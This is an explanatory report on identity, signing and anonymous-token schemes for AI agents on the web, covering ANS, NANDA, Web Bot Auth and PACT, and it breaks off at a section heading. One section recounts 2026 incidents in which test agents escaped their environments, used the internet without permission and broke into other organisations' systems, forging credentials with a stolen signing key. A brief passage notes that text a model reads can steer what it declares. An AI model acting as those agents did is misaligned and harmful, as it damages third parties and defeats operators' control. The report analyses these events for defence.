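Raskar, Chari and colleagues argue in *Upgrade or Switch* (2025) that agents will overwhelm both DNS and the certificate system. They belong to Project NANDA, a group with members from MIT and several companies that is designing an alternative, so they are not neutral.

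They expect trillions of agents that appear and disappear within seconds, move between hosts and create helpers. These agents would need to find and check each other in milliseconds. But a change to a DNS record can take 24 to 48 hours to reach everyone, because some internet providers keep old answers longer than the domain's owner asked. Revoking a certificate takes minutes, and no existing system could handle revocations for trillions of them. They also point out that a certificate contains no information about an agent's code or behaviour.

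The paper compares three options.

| Option | What changes | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | DNS pushes out updates in under a second, DNS records describe what agents can do, and certificates come with fresh proof that nobody has revoked them | 12 to 18 months |
| Switch | Agents get cryptographic identifiers, which a new lookup service translates into addresses | 3 to 5 years |
| Hybrid | Central registries cover high-risk agents, a looser federation covers the rest, and gateways connect the two | Not given |

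Raskar and colleagues think some combination is most likely. The timetable for the upgrade looks very optimistic because it includes worldwide adoption of IPv6, the newer internet address system. By the paper's figures, IPv6 carried only about 44% of traffic in 2025, more than 25 years after its introduction.

Slow name updates and lookups are a smaller problem than they first appear. The 24-to-48-hour delay is a worst case from a DNS company's help page, and it matters only when an agent's public address changes. Large platforms normally keep the same address and move work between machines behind it. Raskar and colleagues estimate that an agent takes between a quarter of a second and three seconds to complete an external task, mostly because the language model has to run. Saving a few dozen milliseconds on a lookup would hardly be noticeable.

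The complaint about revocation is stronger, because software can do a lot in a few minutes and browsers have never enforced revocation reliably. But the paper doesn't measure how often agents would need revocation, or how quickly.

### Does every agent need a public name?

Most of the argument depends on how many agents need their own public name. If a trillion agents each had a certificate that lasted 160 hours, CAs would have to issue and log about 1.7 million certificates every second. No existing CA could do that. Raskar and colleagues also calculate that renting a separate IPv4 address, the older and scarcer kind, for each of a trillion agents would cost about $400 billion a month.

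A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know which operator sent it and, if something goes wrong, which of the operator's customers was responsible. The operator's domain and a pseudonym for the customer would be enough. The agent itself wouldn't need a public name, just as more than five billion people use the internet without one for each browser. Meta and OpenAI already send most of the agent traffic that sites can recognise, so two domains would identify the operators behind most of that traffic. A helper agent that exists for four seconds doesn't need a public name either, as long as someone is responsible for the agent that created it.

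Raskar and colleagues consider keeping many agents behind one platform's domain, with addresses such as agent1.platform.example. They call this a walled garden and object that the platform could watch every interaction, slow down some agents and keep control of their names. An agent that moved to another host would lose its address. These are good reasons for a business to want its own domain, but they matter much less to the shop, which benefits from one accountable company to complain to. A separate public name for every agent could even make things worse for the shop, because Sybil attackers and whitewashers need cheap names.

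The case for a public name is strongest for agents that strangers have to find, such as a supplier's invoicing agent or an airline's booking agent. There will probably be about as many of these agents as businesses with websites. DNS and the CAs already serve actively maintained websites, which number 193 million according to the paper.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) takes the upgrade approach. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (Huang, Narajala and colleagues, 2025) proposed the first version, which Courtney and colleagues replaced with a simpler one. Courtney works for GoDaddy, the largest seller of domain names.

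Suppose a company wants to register version 1.5.0 of its support agent at support.example.com. A registration authority first checks that the company controls the domain, as a CA would. The agent then gets two certificates. One is an ordinary web certificate for the domain, and the other contains a name with the version number, ans://v1.5.0.support.example.com. The authority records the registration in a public log, and the company adds records to its DNS. Other agents can then look up the support agent.

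```
1. DNS query:   _ans.support.example.com
   Answer:      version 1.5.0, protocol, address of the agent's description
2. DNS query:   _ans-badge.support.example.com
   Answer:      version 1.5.0, address of the log entry
3. Connection:  the server presents its certificate for support.example.com
4. Comparison:  does the certificate match the one in the log entry?
```

The client chooses how much to check. At the Bronze level, it checks the certificate as any browser would. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's signed DNS records, and at Gold it checks the log as well. If the client can't reach the log, it falls back to the Silver checks and records that it did. An attacker who can block access to the log can therefore reduce a Gold check to a Silver one, much as attackers could block browsers' checks for revoked certificates.

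ANS can identify clients as well as servers. When a registered agent contacts another, it presents its second certificate. A private CA has to issue this one, because the rules for public CAs don't allow such names in website certificates. Using a private CA avoids Chrome's restrictions but removes the browser makers' power to punish a bad CA. If the private CA failed as DigiNotar did, each site that had installed its root would have to find out and remove the root itself. Courtney and colleagues hope that a standards body will eventually govern a market of competing registration authorities, but they leave this to future work.

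ANS would not by itself prevent the $50,000 fraud. An attacker who owns a look-alike domain can register an agent under it and pass even the Gold checks, because the attacker controls that domain. The payment agent would have to already know the supplier's correct domain or require proof of the legal organisation behind the agent. ANS has a field for a Legal Entity Identifier, an international code for companies, but the field is optional.

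The version number also doesn't prove which software an agent is running. A company is supposed to register an agent again after every change to its software, and the log then shows which version the company declared and when. But the registration authority doesn't inspect the running software, so a company can replace the model and keep the old version number. Sine (2026), GoDaddy's chief strategy and legal officer, writes in *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* that ANS lets businesses verify whether an agent's software matches its registered version, but Courtney and colleagues list the technology that would do this as future work.

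Sine also describes a supplier that buys a procurement agent and quietly makes it favour the supplier's own products. ANS checks for new owners by repeating the domain test and monitoring the public record of who registered the domain. But Raskar and colleagues point out that registrars now hide most of those records for privacy. And if the supplier bought the company that owned the domain, the record might not change.

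### The NANDA index

The NANDA index comes from the same group as *Upgrade or Switch*. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each agent a small central record that rarely changes and a longer document, called AgentFacts, that can change at any time. AgentFacts lists the agent's current addresses, abilities and any certifications.

```
1. Index query:  agent:Company:TranslationAssistant
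   Answer:       a signed record with the agent's ID, two addresses for its
                 AgentFacts, a routing service, and a lifetime of one hour
2. Fetch:        AgentFacts, from the company's domain or from another host
3. Check:        signatures of the organisations that certified the claims
4. Connection:   to an address listed in AgentFacts
```

The second host for AgentFacts protects privacy by letting a client read about an agent without revealing that interest to the company that runs the agent. ANS leaves private lookups to outside services. The index can also point to a company's own registry instead of listing each of the company's agents.

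Despite the criticism of DNS, this lookup still uses it. Both AgentFacts addresses in the example contain ordinary domain names, so the client needs DNS to find them and normally relies on a web certificate to connect securely. NANDA adds a layer on top of existing web infrastructure, and the paper presents it as one that does not abandon that infrastructure.

Its main addition is signed claims. A web certificate covers only a name, while AgentFacts could include an auditor's statement that an agent translates accurately or keeps no data. The value of such a statement depends on who signed it. In the paper's full example, Salesforce both provides the agent and certifies it. Each client would have to choose which issuers to accept, a decision that browser makers now make for billions of people. Raskar and colleagues leave dispute resolution and much of the governance to later work.

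Some of the technical targets also look doubtful. Each index record is supposed to fit in 120 bytes, but the addresses and names in the paper's example take up more than 200 characters before the signature. The paper claims revocation in under a second, with credentials that last less than five minutes. If a bad agent sent one request a second, a client that relied only on expiry could accept up to 300 of them. To block the agent sooner, the client would have to check the issuer's revocation list on every request, which adds a delay and brings back the problem of what to do when no answer arrives.

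### Adoption and commercial interests

ANS has influential backers, but there is little public evidence of its use. GoDaddy (2025) opened its ANS interface to developers in November 2025. The Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts many open-source projects, announced in June that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard, with supporting statements from Cloudflare, Salesforce and Cisco. By November, Sine described it as a Linux Foundation project. Neither the announcement nor Sine's article gives the number of registered agents. The technical specification is still a draft without formal standing, and the April version was due to expire on 15 October 2026.

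In May, the Linux Foundation also launched DNS-AID, which helps agents find each other through DNS. For example, a record at _chatbot._mcp._agents.example.com tells a client how to reach a company's chatbot (Help Net Security, *DNS-AID lets AI agents find and verify each other through DNS*). ANS is designed to work alongside DNS-AID.

*Beyond DNS* is a design paper and reports no registrations. Even a large number of registrations would not prove much, since most of those under ERC-8004 lack a valid file or a declared service.

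The companies behind these proposals would profit from their success. GoDaddy sells domain names and certificates, and every agent in ANS needs both. Infoblox, which developed DNS-AID and supports ANS, sells DNS services. ANS gives a better identity score to agents whose certificates verify their organisation. CAs charge for those certificates, while basic ones are free. But the extra income from domain names may be modest, because a company that already owns example.com can create support.example.com and as many other agent names as it likes at no charge.

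## Signed web requests (Web Bot Auth)

A web certificate lets an agent check which shop it has reached, but the shop still has to work out who sent the agent. Web Bot Auth is a set of draft internet standards for signing requests from automated clients. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general standard from 2024 for signing chosen parts of a web request or reply. Web Bot Auth adds rules for which parts an agent must sign and where a site can find the key to check the signature.

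### One signed request

Suppose a company at assistant.example runs the agent shopping for a water filter. The company first creates a private key and a public key. It publishes the public key at a fixed address on its domain, in a file called a key directory.

```
https://assistant.example/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory
```

When the agent opens a product page, the operator's software adds three headers to the request. This example follows the newest working-group draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), with the key and signature shortened.

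```
GET /carbon-filter HTTP/1.1
Host: filters.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig1");
                 created=1796472000;expires=1796472060;
                 keyid="Qx7d...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mB41...:
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The domain where the operator publishes its public key |
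| Signature-Input | The list of what the agent signed, with the details below |
| "@authority" | The site's name, here filters.example |
| "@method" and "@path" | The type of request (GET fetches a page) and the page's address on the site |
| created and expires | When the signature starts and stops being valid, in seconds since the start of 1970. This one lasts a minute |
| keyid | A hash of the public key, which tells the site which key to use |
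| tag | A label that separates Web Bot Auth from other uses of signatures |
| Signature | The signature itself |
| sig1 | A label that links the three headers |

The software writes the listed parts and details into a short text and signs it with the private key. The shop then takes four steps.

1. It fetches the key directory from assistant.example over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
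2. It finds the key that matches the keyid.
3. It rebuilds the short text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If somebody has changed the page's address on the way, the texts differ and the check fails.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

If everything matches, the shop knows that somebody with a key published by assistant.example signed the request. If the signature is wrong or has expired, the request is invalid. If the shop can't decide, for example because the key directory is offline, the request is "unverified". Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an unverified request as one clue among others, since an outage isn't evidence about the sender.

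A mistake in step 2 can let one sender impersonate another. Suppose a fraudster publishes his own key at crook.example and sends the shop a request that correctly names that domain, so the shop stores the key. He then signs a second request with the same key but names OpenAI's domain in the Signature-Agent header. A shop that looks up keys only by their keyid will find the fraudster's key, accept the signature and attribute the request to OpenAI. OpenAI can't detect this, because the shop never contacts OpenAI's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the domain and the key as a pair.

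### What signatures add to user-agent strings and IP lists

Any client can copy another's user-agent string, but it can't sign as another operator without that operator's private key. Some pages display properly only if the user-agent string identifies the visitor as Chrome, so an honest agent may have a good reason to send Chrome's name. If it signs its requests, it can do that and still identify its operator.

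IP lists are harder to fake but awkward to maintain. Meunier and Major point out that a cloud company owns the addresses its customers use, so an address on an agent operator's list may also appear on the cloud company's list. A small operator could buy its own addresses, but they are expensive and may carry a previous owner's bad reputation. A signature stays valid when the operator changes address or cloud provider, and publishing a key costs almost nothing.

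Like client certificates, signatures fit cloud agents better than local ones. An operator can keep the private key on its own servers and sign all its cloud agents' requests there. Local agents can't safely share one key, and if the operator gave each copy its own key, every site could use it to track that copy's user. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individuals for this reason. A local agent could instead ask the operator's server to sign each request, but the operator would then learn which sites its users visit.

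### Replaying a signed request

Anyone who copies a signed request can resend it until the signature expires. Encryption hides the headers from outsiders, so the copy would most likely come from a proxy that relays the traffic or from someone with access to the proxy's logs. A shop that receives a signed request can't reuse the signature at another shop, because the signature covers the site's name.

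The harm a copied signature can do depends on which parts of the request the operator signed. The draft requires only the site's name (or the page's full address) and the Signature-Agent entry, and it recommends a lifetime of no more than 24 hours. A signature that covers only the site's name and the Signature-Agent entry works for any page and any action on the site. At one request a second, a thief could use it 86,400 times in a day. With the signature in the example above, the thief could only fetch the same product page for one minute.

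Orders need more protection than page visits, because the details of an order are in the body of the request, which the signature doesn't cover by default. If the agent orders one filter, someone with the signed request could change the quantity to 50 or replace the delivery address, and the signature would still be valid. An operator can prevent this by adding a hash of the body to the request and signing the hash too. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no body. A shop that accepts orders from agents should probably require the signed hash.

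A site can also ask for a nonce, a random value that a client may use only once, and reject any request that repeats one. To stop every replay, a large site has to share the list of used values among all its servers without delay. The draft lets each site decide whether to require a nonce.

Christopher Patton of Cloudflare told the working group that maintains the web's basic protocol that he and Jonathan Hoyland were concerned that the signatures might not be secure enough for this purpose (Patton, 2025). They proposed a stronger remedy, which was to tie each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would fail on any other connection. The September 2026 draft instead keeps signatures independent of the connection so that they still work when a proxy forwards the request. This matters for the many shops that use a company such as Cloudflare, which receives the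 visitor's request on one connection and forwards it on another.

### Stolen keys

If a thief gets the private key itself, he can sign new requests of any kind. The operator should then replace the public key in its directory, but sites with a stored copy of the directory will accept the old key until they refresh that copy. In the draft's sample directory, a copy stays fresh for 24 hours, so a shop that fetched it a minute before the change could accept the thief's requests for almost another day.

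Meunier and Major state that the protocol has no revocation, and an operator cannot alert sites to a stolen key before they next refresh their copies of its keys. The operator can tell sites to refresh every five minutes, but then it has to keep its directory online constantly and answer far more requests. If a refresh fails, sites are supposed to keep the old keys, because otherwise one broken server would lock an operator's agents out of every site. A thief who could also knock the directory offline might keep a stolen key working for longer.

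### Status and adoption

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group on Web Bot Auth on 23 October 2025. According to its page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group was due to submit the signing standard for final review by April 2026 and practical guidance by August. It missed the April deadline. The draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google became an official working-group document only on 1 September 2026 and had not gone to final review by then.

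Part of the delay may come from disagreement about what the standard is for. At an IETF meeting in November, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the early drafts and wanted the group to define the problem first (IETF minutes, 2025). Campbell suggested that client certificates (mutual TLS) would take fewer resources. The September draft lists eight uses, such as limiting how many requests an operator sends and checking the operator's conduct in the site's logs. The list answers the request for use cases, but it doesn't settle whether signatures would serve them with the fewest resources.

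Large companies have started using the drafts without waiting for a standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests by the end of 2025. Google introduced a user agent called Google-Agent in March 2026 for agents that run on its own servers. Google's change log shows that on 4 May the company published instructions for checking these agents' signatures. Only some of Google-Agent's requests carry a signature, according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, so Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings as well.

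On the receiving side, Google reports that the major bot-detection services, content-delivery networks and web firewalls support Web Bot Auth. The online guide *web-bot-auth* names Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel. A small shop that uses one of these services may not have to write any code to support it. Cloudflare also accepts a signature as proof of identity for Verified status.

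Support in these services doesn't show how much agent traffic is signed. Meta and OpenAI send most of the agent traffic that sites can recognise, so their choices matter far more than those of the next 20 operators. If Meta signed nothing, more than half of that traffic would be unsigned even if every other operator signed all its requests.

Google also suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can send the page first and check the signature afterwards. If the check fails, the site can refuse the caller's later requests. This is fine for a price list, but a shop that accepts an order this way may ship the goods to a fraudster before it learns that the check failed.

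### The Signature Agent Card

A verified signature gives the shop a domain name, which may mean nothing to the shop's owner. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose that operators also publish a description of their agent in a standard format. A card for the water-filter agent might include these entries:

```
client_name:             Assistant
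contacts:                abuse@assistant.example
rfc9309-product-token:   AssistantBot      (its name in robots.txt)
rfc9309-compliance:      User-agent, Disallow
trigger:                 fetcher           (a user starts each request)
rate-expectation:        at most 5 requests a second
jwks_uri:                address of the key directory
```

Every field is optional, but a card must contain at least one. The contact address may be the most useful entry, because a shop that suspects a hijacked agent needs to reach somebody quickly. In the robots.txt entries, an operator would state which rules it follows. OpenAI and Anthropic already explain this in their own documentation, in different places and formats, but a site's software could read a card automatically.

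The operator writes its own card, so a site can't assume it is true. A site could check some entries, such as the request rate, against its own logs, but it couldn't check the stated purpose that way.

A registry in this proposal is a list of web addresses that lead to cards, and anyone could keep one. It could be a file on GitHub, a service run by a company such as Cloudflare or Amazon (employees of both wrote the proposal), or a shop's own list of the agents it accepts. The body that manages the internet's technical names would keep an official list of the permitted field names, but not of the agents.

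Guerreiro and colleagues set no conditions for joining a registry, so one keeper might list every card it receives while another might investigate each operator first. Sites could combine several lists or switch between them, as mail providers do with blocklists, which could weaken Cloudflare's position as gatekeeper. But most small sites would probably use whatever list their network provider chose. A registry may also require a login and keep its contents private, in which case an operator might not be able to find out whether it is listed.

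The proposal is unfinished. The May 2026 version still had gaps where the privacy section and the format for request limits should be.

### Unsigned agents and cheap names

Signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues argue that systems such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective because not all browsing agents identify themselves. That is true if the aim is to catch abusers, but Meunier and Major have the more modest aim of helping honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

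A site can't easily treat a missing signature as a warning, because people don't sign their requests either. Suppose a shop gets 100,000 visits, 97,000 from people and 3,000 from agents, and two thirds of the agents sign. Of the 98,000 unsigned visits, only 1,000, or about 1%, come from agents. Blocking all unsigned visits would stop those agents but also turn away every human customer. Even if every honest agent signed, a dishonest one could still pass as a person. Meunier and Major also write that an unsigned request gives a site no evidence about its sender.

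Signing doesn't keep out fraudsters, who can register a domain, publish a key and pass every check. The draft includes no measures to prevent whitewashing, which is replacing a name that has a bad reputation with a new one. The working group's charter also excludes reputation, so each site has to decide how to treat an unfamiliar name.

### One signature for many users

A signature from Meta's platform wouldn't identify the user behind the request, so blocking all requests with Meta's signature would be as unfair as blocking Meta's IP addresses. Both the draft and the group's charter leave identifying the user out of scope. An operator could add a signed header with a pseudonym for each customer, but no site can make the operator do this or check that two pseudonyms belong to different people.

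The name may not belong to the company that controls the agent, because some companies rent cloud browsers to agent developers. If the browser company signs the requests, the shop sees the browser company's name. The draft therefore allows two signatures on one request, one from the agent's developer and one from the browser company. Together they show that the browser company forwarded a request that carried the developer's signature. Meunier and Major caution that this doesn't prove the developer authorised the browser company to act for it.

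A hijacked agent's requests also carry a correct signature. Nobody has stolen a key or changed the request after signing, so checking the signature does not reveal the hijacking.

### Identity or intent

Critics of signing conclude that sites need evidence of what an agent is trying to do. TinyFish, which builds web agents, points out in a newsletter title that Web Bot Auth signs the sender. Xu and Li add that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, so a signature doesn't even show that a language model is involved. A shop that receives an order mostly cares whether a customer wants the filter and will pay for it, and a famous operator's name is only indirect evidence of that.

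*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes additional headers in which an agent would declare its identity, its intent and the user it represents, who could remain anonymous. The agent could also attach a token that links it to the user's existing account. The agent's operator would sign the declaration, and sites would check it against a registry of operators. Sites could then offer agents different levels of access instead of only admitting or blocking them.

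Declared intent is weak evidence, though. If the operator's software fills in the header, it will write "purchase" for both an order the user wanted and an order an attacker caused. If the language model fills it in, an attacker can use text the model reads to control what it writes. A dishonest operator can declare whatever gets the best treatment. The IETF group has excluded a standard vocabulary for intent from its work, which seems sensible until someone explains how a site could check what is declared.

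Supporters of signing reply that accountability has to begin with a known operator. A statement of intent is worth little if the site doesn't know who made it. Meunier and Major similarly write that such extra information is only worth as much as the party that provides it. If the request was signed, a shop that receives a fraudulent order can send the operator a record of the request, which the operator can't easily deny having signed. The operator can then look up which user was involved and what the agent had read just before the order, which the shop couldn't have found out by itself.

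This reply is convincing about where to begin, but it assumes the operator keeps good records and answers complaints, and it helps mainly after the harm is done. Better evidence of intent would have to come from the user, for example as a signed limit on what the agent may buy. The shop would still need to know which operator's agent was presenting that limit.

### The break-ins disclosed in 2026

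In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies were testing how well their models could carry out cyberattacks on practice targets. Because these operators are among the best known in the field, the incidents are useful for judging how much a known operator's signature could achieve.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, itself detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) explains that the company's monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and that a combination of these alerts revealed the break-in. Staff then used other AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but they did not know which model was behind it.

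OpenAI did not recognise its own agents at first. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to one of the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. These matches connected the two investigations, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

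OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were using the internet without permission. The people who led the response to a related security problem in July did not understand how significant this was.

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reports that the earliest cases dated from April and that the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

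Signing would almost certainly not have prevented any of this. An operator has little reason to set up signatures for test agents that are not supposed to reach the internet. The targets, like nearly all sites, had to accept unsigned requests, and the agents got in through stolen credentials, weak passwords and other security flaws. Valid signatures from OpenAI or Anthropic might even have made the requests look more trustworthy.

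Signatures could have helped with attribution if each company had signed everything that left its test network. Hugging Face might then have contacted OpenAI several days earlier. That could have limited the damage, because the agents continued to attack OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. But the agents also sent some traffic through other companies' services, and the requests those services sent on would not have carried OpenAI's signature. In Anthropic's case, a signature would have put the company's name in the victims' logs, but organisations that had noticed nothing had no reason to search them.

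The OpenAI incident also shows why an operator should keep its signing key away from its agents. The agents obtained a signing key for one of OpenAI's internal services and used it to forge administrator credentials. If they had also obtained OpenAI's Web Bot Auth key, they could have sent verified requests in the company's name from anywhere. A separate signing server would protect the key, but it would still sign harmful requests unless the operator checked them first. Anthropic's list of measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely includes testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the test logs in real time.

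## Anonymous access tokens (Privacy Pass and PACT)

A shop can use signed requests to identify the operator that sent an agent, but not which of the operator's users it is acting for. The shop doesn't need users' names if it only wants to stop any one visitor from opening more than 100 pages an hour, but it does need to count each visitor's pages, which usually means recognising visitors when they come back. Anonymous access tokens are meant to let a site enforce such a limit without recognising anybody.

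Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, warns that as sites find it harder to tell people from bots, many ask for an email address or a login, which lets companies track people across sites.

### Decentralised, anonymous or accountable

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that a system for limiting access can have only two of three properties: decentralisation (no single party decides who takes part), anonymity, and accountability (a visitor who misbehaves faces consequences later).

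Suppose the water-filter shop wants to enforce its limit of 100 pages an hour. If it counts pages with a cookie, anybody can visit without giving a name, but an abuser can delete the cookie and start again. If it makes visitors log in with another company's account, a blocked account stays blocked, but the shop learns who the visitor is and the other company learns about the visit. The shop could also accept Apple's Private Access Tokens, which Apple devices have used since 2022. Each device gets a limited supply of tokens that don't identify it, but only Apple's customers can get them.

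Each of the three methods lacks one property, which fits Cloudflare's claim but doesn't prove it, and Cloudflare offers no proof. Part of the claim is well founded. Somebody has to vouch for visitors, because a limit is useless if they can create new identities at will. That doesn't mean a single company has to do all the vouching. Cloudflare calls decentralisation mandatory on the open web and hopes to achieve all three properties by letting many organisations vouch for visitors.

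### Privacy Pass, step by step

Privacy Pass began in 2018 as a way to spare users of Tor, an anonymity network, from repeatedly solving Cloudflare's CAPTCHAs. It is now an internet standard. An organisation called the attester checks the user, and an issuer signs the tokens. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how Privacy Pass could limit an AI agent, with the agent's platform as the attester.

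1. The user logs in to the platform, which allows each user 100 tokens an hour.
2. The agent's software picks a long random number, called a nullifier. It disguises the number and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised number with its private key and returns it.
4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original nullifier. The nullifier and the signature together are the token.
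5. The agent sends the token to the shop with a request. The shop checks the signature and makes sure that it has never seen this nullifier before.

The disguise is called blinding. In one common version, all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed number. In this toy example, the fixed number is 33, the public key is 3 and the private key is 7.

```
Agent picks:       nullifier 5, blinding number 2
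Agent sends:       5 × 2^3 = 40          remainder 7
Issuer signs:      7^7     = 823,543     remainder 28
Agent unblinds:    28 / 2  = 14
Shop checks:       14^3    = 2,744       remainder 5, the nullifier
```

The issuer handled 7 and 28, while the shop received 5 and 14. Other pairs of nullifier and blinding number would also have produced 7, so the issuer can't tell which token it signed, even if the shop shows it every token. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits.

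The system works at scale. Cloudflare's network handles billions of tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' IP addresses. Mozilla points out that in the successful uses, a few companies agreed in advance on who issues tokens and who accepts them.

### Why a site can't take tokens back

Suppose an agent spends three of its 100 tokens on attempts to guess a password. The shop can refuse those three requests, but the agent still has 97 tokens. The shop can't cancel them because the blinding is designed to make them indistinguishable from other users' tokens. The issuer could change its key, but that would cancel every other user's tokens too.

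With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), the issuer doesn't have to sign every token. A user gets one credential and derives up to a fixed number of single-use tokens from it for each site. The sites can't link these tokens to each other. But a malicious user can still use the full number of tokens at every site, because ARC has no way to withdraw a credential.

### A balance the site can change but not read

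Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) replace the stack of tokens with one credential that holds a balance. For example, the shop might issue a credential with 20 credits and charge one credit for a page. The agent presents the credential, which then stops working, and the shop returns a new one with 19 credits and a fresh nullifier.

If the shop could read the balance, it could give a visitor an unusual balance and recognise them when they returned. ACT therefore hides the balance, and the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof to convince the shop that the remaining balance is not negative without revealing anything else. The agent proves that it knows a set of binary digits that add up to the hidden balance, such as 10011 for 19 (16 + 2 + 1). This works because a negative number has no such digits. The mathematical form of the credential lets the shop subtract the charge without reading the balance.

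The shop can deduct more credits for suspicious requests, for example eight for a failed login. If it is sure it is under attack, it can keep the old credential and return nothing, which leaves the agent with no credits. Mozilla adds that a site could raise the balance of a visitor who behaves well.

This control requires extra computation. The table adds up Cloudflare's measurements of how long a server takes to issue and check enough tokens or credentials for 1,000 requests. VOPRF tokens are a faster kind of Privacy Pass token that only a holder of the issuer's private key can check.

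| Method | Server time for 1,000 requests | Can the site cut off a user early? | Can one user send several requests at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass, blind RSA | 2.7 seconds | No | Yes |
| Privacy Pass, VOPRF | 0.16 seconds | No | Yes |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | No | Yes |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | Yes | No |

An agent must wait for its new ACT credential before making the next request that needs one. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger counts this as an advantage because it prevents one user from running many sessions on the same credential. He works at Google, which was exploring ACT with Cloudflare as a way to limit AI agents.

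A bigger obstacle is that the issuer and the site must share a private key, so a credential from Cloudflare would work only at sites that use Cloudflare unless the developers switch to a variant that uses more computing resources.

### The four parts of PACT

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) combine a token that works across unrelated sites with a credential whose balance can change. Cloudflare announced the project on 22 June 2026 with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify.

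| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Anchor | An organisation that knows something about the user that is hard to fake in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number |
| Endorsement | A single-use token from an Anchor |
| Moderator | The party that sets and enforces the limit, either the site itself or a service that many sites share |
| Credential | An object with a hidden balance, which the Moderator issues in return for an Endorsement and updates on later visits |

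A VPN company would make a good Anchor. Sites often block its customers because they share IP addresses, but each customer pays for a subscription, so an abuser can't cheaply open a thousand accounts. The company would give each subscriber a few Endorsements, which the browser would store. When the subscriber visits a shop for the first time, the browser would exchange an Endorsement for a Credential from the shop's Moderator. Somebody with no Endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or log in.

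The Moderator must not learn which Anchor vouched for the visitor, since that would reveal which VPN, bank or newspaper the visitor uses. The Moderator publishes a list of Anchors it trusts, and the browser proves that its Endorsement carries a valid signature from one of them without revealing which. Each site may have only one Moderator, because the set of Credentials a browser holds could otherwise identify the visitor. On an ordinary visit, the site should learn only whether the visitor is within the limit.

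*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026), the draft that turns PACT into a proposed standard, warns that IP addresses and timing can still identify people even when they use the tokens. If a browser gets a Credential and uses it a moment later, the Moderator can guess that both steps involved the same visitor. A Moderator that trusts only one Anchor also knows which Anchor vouched for the visitor.

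### An agent that loses its user's access

Schlesinger (2026) reported that participants in a PACT workshop in May thought the same design covered both people and AI agents in browsers. Such an agent can carry its user's Credential.

Suppose Maria subscribes to a VPN that gives her two Endorsements a month, and she has already used one this month with another Moderator. A hypothetical company, GateCo, is the Moderator for the water-filter shop, a ticket site and a hotel site. Its new Credentials start with 20 credits.

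| Event | Charge | Credits left | What GateCo learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's browser exchanges an Endorsement for a Credential | None | 20 | A trusted Anchor vouched for somebody |
| Her agent compares filters at the shop | 2 | 18 | The visitor has enough credits |
| The agent reserves 40 seats on the ticket site and abandons them | 15 | 3 | The visitor has enough credits |
| The agent tries to reserve 40 more | GateCo returns no Credential | 0 | The visitor has enough credits, but is abusing the site |
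| Maria opens the hotel site herself | None | 0 | The visitor has no Credential |

Maria has no Endorsement left to exchange for a new Credential. Until the VPN gives her more, she has to solve a CAPTCHA or log in at all three sites, even though the agent misbehaved at only one of them and she may be browsing without it. GateCo doesn't know that the visits were related.

Schlesinger and colleagues intend users to bear the consequences of what their agents do. That gives Maria a reason to choose a careful agent, but she faces the same penalty if an attacker hijacks it. She would also find it hard to appeal. GateCo has no record connecting her to the abandoned seats, so it can't explain why she lost her Credential or check her version of events.

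An abuser can get around the penalty by obtaining more Endorsements. Schlesinger and colleagues give the total number of abusive requests as X × E, where X is the number an abuser can make before losing a Credential and E is the number of Endorsements the abuser holds. If X is 30, a VPN subscriber who uses both monthly Endorsements with GateCo can make 60 abusive requests a month. At $5 each, 100 VPN subscriptions would allow 6,000 requests for $500, or about 8 cents per request. That is about 40 times the price of a new residential proxy address in the earlier example. PACT could therefore make large-scale abuse much more expensive if every Anchor is as hard to fake as a paid subscription.

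### An operator that vouches for its agents

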